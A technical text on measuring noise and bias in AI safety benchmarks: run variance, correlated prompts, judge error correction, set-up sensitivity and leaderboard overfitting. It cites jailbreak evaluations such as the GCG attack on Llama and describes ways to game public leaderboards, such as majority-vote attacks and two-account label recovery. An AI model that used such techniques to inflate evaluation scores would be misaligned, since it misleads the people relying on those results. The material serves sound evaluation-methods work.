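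## Finding the noise that the number of examples does not show

The intervals and tests so far assume that the examples are independent, the labels are correct and the set-up is fixed. Each assumption can fail on a leaderboard of any size. To find the error that the intervals and tests leave out, organisers can list every step between an example and its score, then change one step at a time and measure how much the scores change.

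| Source of error | How to measure it | Do more examples reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random outputs | Run the same system again on the same examples | Yes, and so do more runs |
| Related examples | Compare the scores of groups of related examples | Only if they come from new groups |
| Judge and label errors | Have people check a random sample of each system's outputs | Not the systematic part |
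| Prompt, decoding and scoring rule | Rerun or rescore under each defensible setting | No |

The variances of independent random errors add up. But evaluators choose a prompt template or scoring rule rather than drawing it at random, so its effect is easier to understand as a range of scores.

### Variation between runs

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and comply the next time. Suppose that request i gets a harmful answer with probability pᵢ, and that these probabilities average p. The variance of a single outcome then has two parts:

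p(1 − p) = average of (pᵢ − p)² + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first part data variance, because it comes from the choice of examples, and the second prediction variance, because it comes from random outputs. Averaging over K runs divides only the second part by K. With n requests, the squared standard error of the score is

(data variance + prediction variance / K) / n

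Two models each give harmful answers to 30% of 100 requests on average. The first complies with half the requests 10% of the time and with the other half 50% of the time. The second always complies with 30 requests and never with the other 70.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Data variance | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Prediction variance | 0.17 | 0 |
| Standard error, one run | 0.046 | 0.046 |
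| Standard error, five runs | 0.027 | 0.046 |
| Standard error, unlimited runs | 0.020 | 0.046 |

The one-run standard error already includes both kinds of noise, so adding run-to-run variation to it would count that variation twice. Four extra runs cut the error by about 40% for the first model but don't reduce it for the second.

The opposite mistake is to run a benchmark several times and publish the spread of the results as the error bar. For the second model that spread would be zero, even though a new set of requests would typically move its score by four or five points. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, for measuring only prediction noise.

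Separating the data variance from the prediction variance requires at least two runs and a correction. With five runs of the first model, the variance of the 100 request averages would be about 0.074, nearly twice the true data variance, because each average still contains a fifth of the prediction variance. The correction is the variance of the five outcomes for each request (dividing by 5), averaged over requests and divided by K − 1, where K is the number of runs. Here it is 0.136 / 4 = 0.034, and subtracting it from 0.074 leaves the true data variance of 0.04. When Wang drew five answers per question from a mathematics benchmark, omitting the correction made the estimated data variance of a gap between two models wrong by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

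If new examples are free, they are always a better use of model calls than repeat runs, because they reduce both the noise from the choice of examples and the noise between runs on the same example. But safety examples are expensive to write and check, so repeat runs are worth considering.

### How much averaging gains

Repeat runs help most in a paired comparison of two similar models. Pairing cancels most of the data variance, but the models' random outputs are independent, so their prediction variances add.

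Wang measured this on millions of question-level results from public leaderboards and controlled experiments, computing the standard error of the gap for every pair of models with similar scores. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with about 1,000 answers per problem from each model, the data part of that standard error was typically less than half the prediction part. The gains can be large. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang gives the gap that two typical models near 50% accuracy need for significance:

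| Analysis | Gap needed for p below 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 12 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over runs | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over runs | 2 to 4 points |

In another experiment, Wang used 500 software-repair tasks to compare two training runs that started from the same model. With one answer per task, the paired gap between the runs was 1.7 standard errors, which is not significant. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints of each run raised the gap to 3.5 standard errors.

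The total noise was also predictable. With one answer per question, the standard error of the gap between two similar models was roughly the standard error of one model's score, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of questions. Two models near 80% on 100 questions would need a gap of about eight points, or two standard errors, for the difference to be statistically significant. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the outputs are, did not reduce the total noise on a code-reasoning benchmark. Most of the noise was prediction noise at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2.

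These results all come from tests with right and wrong answers. Safety tests may gain less, because a model that refuses every blatant request has almost no prediction variance to remove, and a detector that always gives the same output for the same text has none.

An average over runs can also hide a difference that matters for safety. If one model complies with each request 10% of the time, and another always complies with the same 10% of requests and refuses the rest, both have an attack success rate of 10%. But an attacker who tries each request ten times gets answers to about 65% of requests from the first model and only 10% from the second.

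### Why harder questions do not replace more questions

Agent benchmarks often have few tasks, and a common defence is that the tasks are too hard to solve by luck. Wang accepts this in the extreme case, since nobody would object to a sample of one if a model solved an important open problem. But that success is informative only because it was so unlikely beforehand, so most such tasks would end in failure and give the tester no information. If models solve half the tasks in a benchmark, the tasks are not hard enough for this defence to apply.

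Scores can be noisy even when agents never guess. Suppose two agents solve different tasks, and a third copies one or the other at random on each task. The third agent's total would vary from run to run without any guessing, and the gap between the two real agents has to be large compared with that variation. A hard task that takes hours still gives only a single pass or fail. Wang suggests that small, hard benchmarks will need to get more information from each task, as an interviewer does by looking at how a candidate reached the answer.

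### Related examples

A hundred prompts carry less information than their number suggests if some are variations on others. Suppose they come in groups of m, such as several wordings of one request, and outcomes within a group have correlation r. Each prompt then adds its own variance to the total plus r times that variance for each of the m − 1 others in its group. The variance of the average score is therefore larger than for independent prompts by a factor called the design effect:

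design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. With 100 prompts in ten groups of ten and r at 0.2, the design effect is 2.8 and the effective sample size is about 36. The standard error of an 80% score rises from 0.040 to 0.067. Writing more prompts for the same ten groups would help little, because the effective sample size could never exceed 10/0.2 = 50.

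Safety datasets have many such groups. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, built 900 attack prompts by putting each of 100 harmful requests into nine wrappers, such as a fictional story or a question in the past tense. If r were 0.2, the 900 prompts would count as 346 independent ones, and if r were 0.5, as 180. At 0.5, AdvBench's 24 requests for bomb-making instructions would count as about two.

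Organisers can estimate the design effect from their own results. They tag each example by topic, template or source, compute each group's score and compare the spread of those scores with the spread expected from independent examples. For groups of ten examples and an overall score of 80%, independent examples would give group scores a standard deviation of √(0.16/10) = 0.126. If the observed standard deviation is 0.21, the design effect is (0.21/0.126)², or about 2.8. With only ten groups, this estimate could easily be off by half.

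An interval can account for groups without estimating r, for example by using a bootstrap that draws whole groups instead of single examples. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents respect the limits of an assignment, resamples by task. With as few as ten groups, a bootstrap interval tends to be too narrow, so it is safer to treat the ten group scores as the data and use Student's t-distribution. In the example, this gives 0.80 ± 0.15, almost twice the half-width for independent prompts.

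Paired tests must also account for related examples. Under McNemar's test, a 6 to 0 split among discordant examples is significant, but if all six are rewordings of one request, they are closer to a single piece of evidence. A permutation test can correct for this by swapping the two systems' outputs for all the examples in a related group together.

Repeated runs on one prompt are also related examples, with r equal to the data variance divided by the total variance. For the first model in the table above, r is 0.04/0.21 = 0.19, so the 500 outputs from five runs on 100 requests are equivalent to only about 284 independent examples. Entering n = 500 into the standard formula gives an interval that is too narrow.

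### Correcting for judge errors

The sensitivity of a judge is the share of truly harmful outputs that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it passes. If θ is the true attack success rate, the judge will report

observed rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

With a sensitivity of 0.90, a specificity of 0.95 and a true rate of 10%, the judge correctly flags 9% of all outputs and wrongly flags another 4.5%, so the observed rate is 13.5%. Rogan and Gladen's correction, which dates from 1978 and comes from disease screening, solves the equation for θ:

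θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example this is 0.085/0.85 = 0.10. The denominator is called Youden's J, and the judge shrinks differences between attacks by the same factor. Two attacks with true rates of 10% and 20% would have observed rates of 13.5% and 22%, a gap of 8.5 points instead of 10. If J is close to zero, the judge barely distinguishes harmful from harmless outputs, and the correction becomes very unstable.

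In practice, organisers have to estimate both error rates from outputs that people have also labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include that uncertainty in the variance of the corrected rate. With n test outputs, observed rate p, and m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless outputs in the human-labelled set, it is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / J²

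Suppose the judge flags 27 of 200 outputs (13.5%). The corrected rate is 10% in every row below, but the interval depends on how precisely the organisers know the judge's error rates.

| Human labels used to check the judge | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates known exactly | 0.028 | 4.4% to 15.6% |
| 100 harmful and 100 harmless | 0.037 | 2.8% to 17.2% |
| 20 harmful and 20 harmless | 0.059 | 0% to 21.7% |

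(These are plain normal intervals. Lee and colleagues first add a few imaginary outcomes to each count, which is better for small samples.)

When harm is rare, uncertainty about specificity matters much more than uncertainty about sensitivity, because specificity applies to the 90% of outputs that are harmless. By this formula, the best split of 200 labels would be about 173 harmless outputs and 27 harmful ones. Organisers don't know the labels in advance, so Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of about ten outputs of each kind and use the results to decide how to split the remaining labels.

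The labels used to score a detector competition can be wrong too. If 5% of labels are wrong at random, a detector with 90% true accuracy will score about 86%, and the gaps between detectors' scores will shrink by a tenth. A detector that makes the same mistakes as the labellers will score higher relative to its rivals.

### When judge errors change the order

A judge with the same sensitivity and specificity for every system shrinks the gaps between their scores but, on average, keeps their order. It can reverse the order when its error rates differ between systems. Suppose model A has a true attack success rate of 10% and model B has 12%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 for both. If its specificity is 0.92 on A's outputs and 0.95 on B's, the observed rates are 16.2% and 15.2%, so the safer model looks worse, and testing on more examples would make this wrong order look more certain.

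Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind on exam-style biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but two automatic judges scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. Correcting both models' scores with one shared pair of error rates widened these gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points. The judges' J was 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's.

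Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but left intervals too wide to use, in one case from −64 to +53 points. A method called PPI++ did better. It got the direction right, although it estimated the gap at 13 to 15 points, about three times its true size. PPI++ starts from each model's human-labelled average and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's averages on the full test and the labelled sample, giving the judge less weight when it is poor. Fiedler recommends reporting each model's J and the difference between them, and weakening the claim if J is low or the difference is large.

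Beyer and colleagues found that an automatic judge put o1 ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on StrongREJECT's harmful prompts with a p-value of 0.004, but the p-value was 0.38 with human labels. The judge had underestimated both models, Claude by more than twice as much as o1.

### How well safety judges agree

Bin Safi had eight language models judge the same 900 responses. The share they marked as complying with the harmful request ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. Three small judges caused most of the spread by labelling compliant answers as evasive, often when the harmful content came in a story or a historical account. One of them marked none of another 900 responses as compliant, yet agreed with the reference judge on 78% of them, because most were plain refusals. Publishing how often each judge used each label would expose this failure without further testing. Without the three small judges, the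 highest compliance rate was still 1.7 to 2.8 times the lowest, depending on the set of responses.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports even worse results. It collected human labels for 6,642 outputs from attacks on four models and found that automatic judges did little better than chance. However, it included only outputs that one judge had already flagged as harmful, and people considered about 22% of these harmful. The main accuracy test also used equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs. The result therefore applies to cases that are likely to fool a judge. Accuracy would be higher on all outputs, which include many obvious refusals.

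Those hard cases matter most for attacks that make many attempts per request and count any success. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs and its errors are independent, 100 attempts will produce at least one false success on 63% of requests, even against a model that never complies. Beyer and colleagues therefore recommend checking the flagged successes by hand. They also ran ten attacks on 25 models and scored over five million outputs with two widely used judges. The success rates from the two judges differed by up to 25 percentage points for some attacks and 24 for some models, so switching judges could change the ranking.

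In other comparisons, judges' totals were closer, though similar totals can hide errors that cancel out. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) had people and GPT-4o label the same 300 outputs. People marked 136 as unsafe and GPT-4o marked 150. On about 3,150 other responses, GPT-4o and a Claude model differed by 1.9 percentage points in the share they called unsafe, which is more than the gap between neighbours on many leaderboards. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found judges generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, but better with explicit content such as violence.

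Human labels are not perfect either. In Bin Safi's study, two people agreed on 85% of one sample and 79% of another. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 outputs by hand for each new attack or defence. If the judge is right on 95 of them, the Wilson interval for its accuracy is 89% to 98%. That is narrow enough to rule out a badly failing judge but too wide to settle a one-point gap. *ScopeBench* verifies mechanically what it can, reports the judge's uncorrected result alongside, and gives the rate corrected using such a check only as a sensitivity analysis.

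### Prompts, decoding and scoring rules

Small details of the set-up can change a score as much as a new method does. Beyer and colleagues ran the GCG attack against Llama 3.1 8B on 100 HarmBench prompts, varying one detail at a time from a reference set-up.

| Set-up | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Reference: Meta's chat template, strict filter on the attack text | 77% |
| Hugging Face's chat template | 85% |
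| Looser filter from a popular GCG implementation | 78% |
| Non-ASCII characters allowed | 73% |
| Model weights compressed to 8 bits | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

A chat template is the fixed text that marks where each speaker's turn begins, and a system message gives the model general instructions. With 100 prompts, differences of one to four points could easily be chance, but the drop to 47% is far too large. In a similar test on Llama 2, mishandling a single space lowered the success rate from 91% to 63%.

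Using the same set-up for every system does not guarantee a fair comparison. Many attacks search for text that makes a model begin its answer with a phrase such as "Sure, here". A model that naturally uses different wording when it agrees is harder to attack this way, so it looks safer than it is. Beyer and colleagues also object to the usual practice of testing only a model's most likely answer. This removes run-to-run noise, but in ordinary use chatbots sample their answers at random, and a model that refuses in its most likely answer may still comply in some of its other answers.

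The scoring rule can matter as much as the set-up. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) rescored a competition in which teams' programs attacked and defended language-model agents over several rounds. Each spread below is the difference in attack success rate between the highest and lowest teams.

| Scoring rule | Spread among defenders | Spread among attackers |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded during the competition | 44.7 points | 23.5 points |
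| Wins caused by defender software failures count as no win | 29.4 | 22.5 |
| Battles with such failures left out | 26.5 | 23.3 |
| Stricter checks of what counts as a successful attack | 21.1 | 19.9 |
| Stricter checks, with harmless actions also filtered out | 21.0 | 18.0 |

The original scoring counted 838 battles with crashes, timeouts or similar failures as wins for the attacker. Leaving out these battles cut the spread among defenders by 18 points but hardly changed the spread among attackers, presumably because all the attackers faced the same failing defenders.

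The wording of a label can change a score. Some models answer a request for theft instructions by explaining how to prevent theft. Bin Safi classed these answers as evasive rather than as refusals, which raised one judge's non-refusal rate by 8.9 points. That decision and two others made after labelling raised the non-refusal rate by 16.3 points in total but barely changed the compliance rate. Compliance had varied most between judges, so a leaderboard that publishes both rates lets readers check each against the other.

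When a leaderboard averages several tests, the ranking also depends on how the tests are weighted. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) scored 121 models in nine areas of safety, security and privacy, then reranked the top 15 with weights suited to six uses, such as healthcare and coding. Switching between uses reversed 27% of the pairwise orderings, and GPT-4o's best and worst ranks were 13 places apart. Across 10,000 random sets of weights, models stayed in the same broad tiers but changed order within them.

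Beyer and colleagues also give arguments against demanding more rigour. Strong attacks need a lot of computing power, so larger tests would slow research and shut out groups that have little of it. Language is ambiguous enough that no judge will be perfect, and automatic judges are the only practical way to score at scale. Image generation advanced quickly despite widely criticised metrics, which suggests that a field can progress with noisy measurements. These are good reasons to keep using small tests in research, where later work can correct a mistaken result. They are weaker reasons in a competition, where one set of scores decides the winner. Rescoring saved outputs with a second judge or another defensible rule also takes far less computing power than running the attacks again.

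## Keeping repeated submissions from distorting the public leaderboard

In most competitions, teams can submit many times and see a public score after each attempt. A team that uses those scores to decide what to try next gradually fits its system to the public examples, so its public score rises by more than its true score, an effect called adaptive overfitting. Scores on a private set stay unbiased if nobody sees them until the competition ends. But teams rely on the public leaderboard to choose among their ideas, and many benchmarks have no private set.

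A team can overfit to the public leaderboard without meaning to. Suppose a change to a detector alters the outcome on 10 of 100 public examples but makes no difference to its true accuracy. The public score will go up 38% of the time, and when it does, the average gain will be about three examples. A team that keeps each change that raises its score and builds on it will climb the leaderboard even if its detector's true accuracy stays the same.

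### Fixed lists and adaptive choices

The simplest case is a team that writes k detectors before seeing any scores and submits them all. Each public accuracy is then an ordinary estimate, and the only bias comes from picking the highest, the winner's curse. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray, limits the probability that any of the k accuracies is off by more than ε to 2k × exp(−2ε²n). Setting that to 5% gives

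ε = √(ln(40k) / 2n)

With 100 examples, ε is 0.14 for one detector, 0.20 for 100 and 0.25 for 10,000. The error grows only as the square root of log(k)/n, so a long list of detectors adds little error.

The formula no longer holds when a team chooses each detector after seeing the scores of earlier ones, because the later detectors then depend on the test examples. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) shows that if organisers return the measured score, the error can grow like the square root of k/n for k submissions and n test examples, so keeping it steady with ten times as many submissions would take ten times as many examples. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) proves that, for k up to n, the error can grow at this rate under any method whose answers stay close to the measured scores.

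### A high score from coin flips

Blum and Hardt show how a team with no knowledge at all can reach a high public score. The labels in their demonstration are coin flips, so no submission can have a true accuracy other than 0.50. The team proceeds as follows:

1. Submit k random lists of yes-or-no answers.
2. Keep the lists with a public accuracy of at least 0.50.
3. Submit a final list that gives, for each example, the majority answer among the kept lists.

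With 100 examples and 100 random lists, the public accuracies scatter around 0.50 with a standard error of 0.05. About 50 lists land in the upper half, and their average accuracy is 0.54. Each kept list therefore has a 54% chance of being right on any one public example, so on average 27 of the 50 votes are correct, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. The majority is right when more than 25 votes are correct. Since 27 is 0.56 standard deviations above 25, the final list has a public accuracy of about 0.71, but it is still right only half the time on new examples.

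| Random submissions, 100 examples | Best single public accuracy | Public accuracy of the majority vote | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

The second column grows slowly, as it should for a fixed list. The third grows much faster, although the team adapts only once, at the last step. The majority vote's expected accuracy is the share of a bell curve that lies below 0.56 × √(k/n) standard deviations above the mean. Smith gives slightly lower figures than this formula, 67% instead of 71% when k equals n and 55% instead of 57% when k is a tenth of n. Instead of discarding the lists that score below one half, Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, reverses every answer in them. That version reached about 0.8 with 1,000 submissions on 1,000 examples.

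Many teams combine the variants that did best on the public leaderboard by averaging or voting, which is the same procedure applied to real detectors instead of random guesses. The resulting gain is partly real and partly overfitting, and the public score doesn't show how much of it is real.

### Submission limits and rounded scores

The most common defence is to limit submissions. DREAM, a series of biomedical prediction contests, often allows only three, according to Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*. The best of three random lists on 100 examples has an expected accuracy of only 0.54. Kaggle mainly limits the rate of submission, which is weaker protection. Five submissions a day for 30 days make 150, enough for the majority vote to reach 0.76. The drawback of strict limits is that honest teams get fewer chances to find out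 what works.

A second defence is to round the scores. When Blum and Hardt wrote, Kaggle rounded to 0.00001, which hides nothing on a test set of 100 examples because accuracy moves in steps of 0.01. Their attack still works with rounding as coarse as 1/√n, which is 0.10 for 100 examples. If the leaderboard shows one decimal, about 18 of the 100 random lists will display 0.6 or more. Those lists have an average accuracy of 0.57, and a majority vote among them reaches 0.73, slightly more than before because the attacker keeps only the luckiest lists.

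Coarse rounding helps against ordinary tinkering, since a net change of two or three correct answers usually doesn't alter the displayed score. Rounding also matters when teams submit numbers instead of yes-or-no answers. Smith describes a query whose average, read to enough digits, reveals the entire data set.

Participants can still recover test labels from a leaderboard that publishes ranks without scores. Zheng describes an attack that needs only two accounts. One submits a list of guessed answers, and the other submits the same list with one answer changed. Whichever account ranks higher has the right answer on that example. The attacker then changes another answer in the leading list and submits it from the trailing account. If that account moves ahead, the new answer is correct; otherwise, the old one was. About 100 submissions are enough to recover 100 labels. A leaderboard that rounds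 its scores therefore has to give the same rank to submissions with the same rounded score.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's own remedy, the Ladder, gives a team new information only when it has made a clear improvement. The organisers choose a step size η. For each new submission, the leaderboard does the following:

1. Compute the public score.
2. If it beats the team's displayed score by more than η, display the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
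3. Otherwise, display the old score again.

The guarantee limits what Blum and Hardt call leaderboard error, the largest gap at any point between the displayed score and the true score of the team's best submission so far. With a suitable step, k submissions and n test examples give an error that is, with high probability, at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). This bound grows slowly with the number of submissions, which appears only inside the logarithm. But because of the cube root, halving the bound takes about eight times as many examples, instead of the usual four.

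The proof works by counting the different submissions a team could make. Each submission depends on what the leaderboard has displayed so far, so the number of possible submissions is limited by the number of possible display histories. A leaderboard that shows exact accuracy on 100 examples can display 101 different scores each time, so after two scores there are up to 10,201 possible third submissions. With the Ladder and a step of 0.1, the display can change only about ten times during the competition, so there are far fewer histories. The fixed-list formula then covers every submission the team might make.

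This works only because the Ladder aims to give an accurate score for a team's best submission rather than for every submission. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no practical algorithm can score every submission accurately once there are more than roughly n² adaptive submissions, where n is the number of test examples.

Zheng noticed that the margin in step 2 is almost redundant. Since the displayed score is always a multiple of η, organisers can get nearly the same effect by displaying each team's best score so far, rounded to the nearest multiple of η, which is easy to implement and explain to participants.

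### The version without a step size

A good step size is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also offer a parameter-free Ladder. It compares a new submission with the team's previous best on each test example and computes the standard deviation s of the differences. The leaderboard shows a new score only if the improvement exceeds s/√n, the standard error of the mean difference over n test examples, and it shows that score to a precision of one example (1/n). This amounts to a one-sided paired test at roughly the 15% level. Blum and Hardt call the test a heuristic because it doesn't account for the number of tests or for submissions being chosen adaptively.

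"The Ladder: A Reliable Leaderboard for Machine Learning Competitions" tested the Ladder against the majority-vote attack on 12,000 coin-flip labels, 4,000 of them public, and averaged five repetitions. Ordinary scoring strongly inflated the final submission's public accuracy, while its accuracy on the other 8,000 labels was about 0.50. (By the formula above, 1,000 random lists are enough for a public accuracy of 0.61.) With the Ladder, the bias was no larger than expected from picking the best of k random lists. Each displayed improvement makes the next one harder to reach. Of 1,000 random lists, only about seven would beat all their predecessors, and fewer would do so by the required margin, so the attacker has very little to combine.

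The Ladder also changed a real ranking only slightly. Blum and Hardt reran the Kaggle photo-quality contest with all 1,785 valid submissions. In the private top ten, the sixth and eighth places swapped, and in the public top ten, the fifth, sixth and seventh changed order. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the rerun tested whether the Ladder disrupts rankings more than whether it prevents overfitting.

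### The Ladder on a hundred examples

The required margin depends on how often the old and new versions disagree. If exactly one of them is right on 10% of examples, s is about √0.10 = 0.32. With 4,000 examples, an improvement has to exceed 0.005. With 100, it has to exceed 0.032, or slightly more than three examples. If the two versions disagree on ten of the 100 examples, the new one exceeds the margin if it is right on seven of them, but not if it is right on only six.

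That margin is both too strict and too lenient. A new version that is truly one point better wins at least seven of the ten only 27% of the time, so the display hides nearly three quarters of such improvements. A version that is no better meets the margin 17% of the time. After ten unrelated changes that have no effect, the chance that the display has shown at least one improvement is about 85%.

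Small edits pass the margin test even more easily. Zheng's attack on the parameter-free version starts from a list with equal numbers of yes and no answers, then swaps one yes with one no in each submission. If both changed answers become correct, the score rises by two examples, which exceeds the required margin of √2, or about 1.4 examples. The leaderboard then shows the new score, and the attacker keeps the swap. A fixed step of five examples blocks this attack because each swap gains at most two.

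Hardt also describes a way around the fixed step. The majority-vote attack fails against the Ladder because random lists of labels soon stop beating the best previous score. But an attacker who is nearly certain of some labels can submit wrong answers for those at first and correct a few at a time, so each submission can improve on the last and the leaderboard keeps updating.

### Small samples and bootstrapped scores

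Chaibub Neto and colleagues looked for weaknesses on small data sets, which are common in medicine. They simulated 120 cases with 1,000 features, split the cases into training, public and final sets of about 40 each, and shuffled the outcomes so that no feature had predictive value. Their attacker first submits 1,000 models, each using one feature. The feature submitted when the displayed score last jumps is one that happens to fit the public cases. The attacker then submits models that pair that feature with each of the others, finds the last jump again, and continues.

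After ten rounds, or nearly 10,000 submissions, the public mean squared error fell to about 0.4. The expected error on the final set was close to 1, the score from always predicting the average. The Ladder restricted how often it gave feedback, but each exact score it displayed contained enough information for the next round.

Their remedy is to display the average score over b bootstrap resamples of the public examples instead of the score itself, with new resamples drawn for each submission, whether or not the team has improved. For an accuracy of 0.80 on 100 examples, this adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.04/√b, which is 0.013 with ten resamples and 0.004 with 100. In the simulation, ten resamples added enough noise to hide the jumps, but 100 or more did not. The noise from ten resamples is equivalent to about one example, so it has little effect on honest teams.

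An attacker can remove the noise by submitting the same predictions many times and averaging the scores, so organisers have to reject duplicates and near-duplicates. Chaibub Neto and colleagues therefore still want to limit submissions, but less strictly. They tested limits on brain-scan data from 628 people, again with shuffled outcomes, and decided in advance how much overfitting to tolerate. The Ladder at the 15% level exceeded that amount at 794 submissions, while the bootstrapped version stayed within it at 1,785, the largest number tested. They suggest 300 as a cautious limit for such a contest.

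An extension of the Ladder handles scores that are not averages over examples, such as F1. It gives the public examples random weights many times and each time recomputes the scores of the new submission and the earlier one it is compared with. It displays a new score only if the new submission scores better in a large enough share of the draws, such as 85%.

### Adding noise to the answers

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) applies a related idea in Thresholdout, a reusable holdout algorithm that compares a system's score on training data with its score on the hidden data. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden examples. If they differ by more than a noisy threshold, it returns the hidden score with noise added and deducts one from a budget. Once the budget runs out, it stops returning scores.

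The theory behind such methods comes from differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can affect the answers, so a team cannot fit its system to particular examples. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the reusable holdout can handle a number of bad hypotheses proportional to the square of the number of hidden examples. This leaves out large constants, so it does not imply that a hundred hidden examples can handle 10,000 bad hypotheses.

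In *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019) worked out those constants. They found that the guarantees improve on sample splitting, where each submission is scored on fresh examples, only when both the data set and the number of submissions are large. For 100 examples and ten submissions, their improved error bound for adding noise to every answer exceeds 1, the full range of the score. Their own method, Guess and Check, lets any procedure propose an answer with an error margin, then checks it against held-out data. It gives much tighter intervals when participants are not trying to overfit, but it must set aside part of the data for the checks.

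Hardt's randomised version, the Shaky Ladder, adds noise both to the comparison with the old score and to the new score it displays. This improves the guaranteed bound on the leaderboard's error from order n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4), where n is the number of test examples. In his simulations of the majority vote, noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n removed most of the bias. That standard deviation is 0.03 with 10,000 examples but 0.30 with 100, so on the smaller set a detector with 0.80 accuracy could be shown with a score anywhere from 0.2 to above 1.

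### Which guarantees hold at a hundred examples

The counting argument lets us compare the options directly. Each bound below is the largest error in accuracy on 100 public examples, at 95% confidence, even if a participant tries to overfit as much as possible. The Ladder's bound comes from Zheng's version of the guarantee, and the others come from the fixed-list formula.

| Feedback | Different submissions the team could make | Error bound |
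|---|---|---|
| One submission | 1 | 0.14 |
| 100 submissions written in advance | 100 | 0.20 |
| 10 submissions, told only whether each is a new best | 1,023 | 0.23 |
| 3 submissions with exact scores | 10,303 | 0.25 |
| 10 submissions with exact scores | about 10¹⁸ | 0.48 |
| 100 submissions with the Ladder | depends on the step | about 0.7 |

An error bound of 0.7 is useless for an accuracy that usually lies between 0.5 and 1. By Zheng's rule of thumb, the Ladder needs 1,000 examples for a precision of 0.1 and a million for 0.01. This rule is optimistic, since his full formula requires about 17,600 examples for a precision of 0.1 with 100 submissions. With a hundred examples, the guarantee is useful only for a very small number of submissions, and even then it is wide compared with the gaps between teams.

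Worst-case bounds don't predict what ordinary teams will do. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) notes that improvements on heavily reused benchmarks have largely carried over to new test sets. A small competition can still use the Ladder's practical features, without its formal guarantee, by capping total submissions and displaying each team's best score rounded to about 0.05.

The more elaborate methods appear to have rarely been used outside research. Blum and Hardt left testing theirs in a live competition to future work, and Chaibub Neto and colleagues planned to use theirs in DREAM contests. Rogers and colleagues describe the weak bounds as a major obstacle to adoption. Competition platforms have mostly relied on submission limits and a private test set, which protects the final result but not the public ranking.

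### Private testing of many variants

Some leaderboards let developers test systems without publishing the scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study led by researchers at Cohere, examined this practice on Chatbot Arena, where Cohere competes. Besides Meta's 27 private variants, it counted ten from Google on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, and none from academic labs.

To measure what a provider gains by publishing only its best score, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the 17-point gap is noise, but a provider could still publish only the higher score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

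How much a provider gains from testing many variants is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* simulated choosing the best of many variants, but its results are inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 from twenty in another. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

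A rough calculation supports the smaller figure for luck alone. On Arena's scale, a 400-point lead corresponds to 10-to-1 odds of winning, and 3,000 votes against equal opponents give a standard error of about 6 points. The luckiest of 50 equally good variants would then score about 14 points too high. When variants truly differ in quality, the provider gains more, but part of the gain is real because it releases a better model. LMArena makes this point in its defence. The complaint about fairness remains if some providers can test far more variants than others, though LMArena says all providers may test many, subject to capacity.

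Private testing also gives providers prompts from the leaderboard's users. In an experiment in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9% when the share of Arena data in its training mix was raised from zero to 70%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed items and uses a language model as judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

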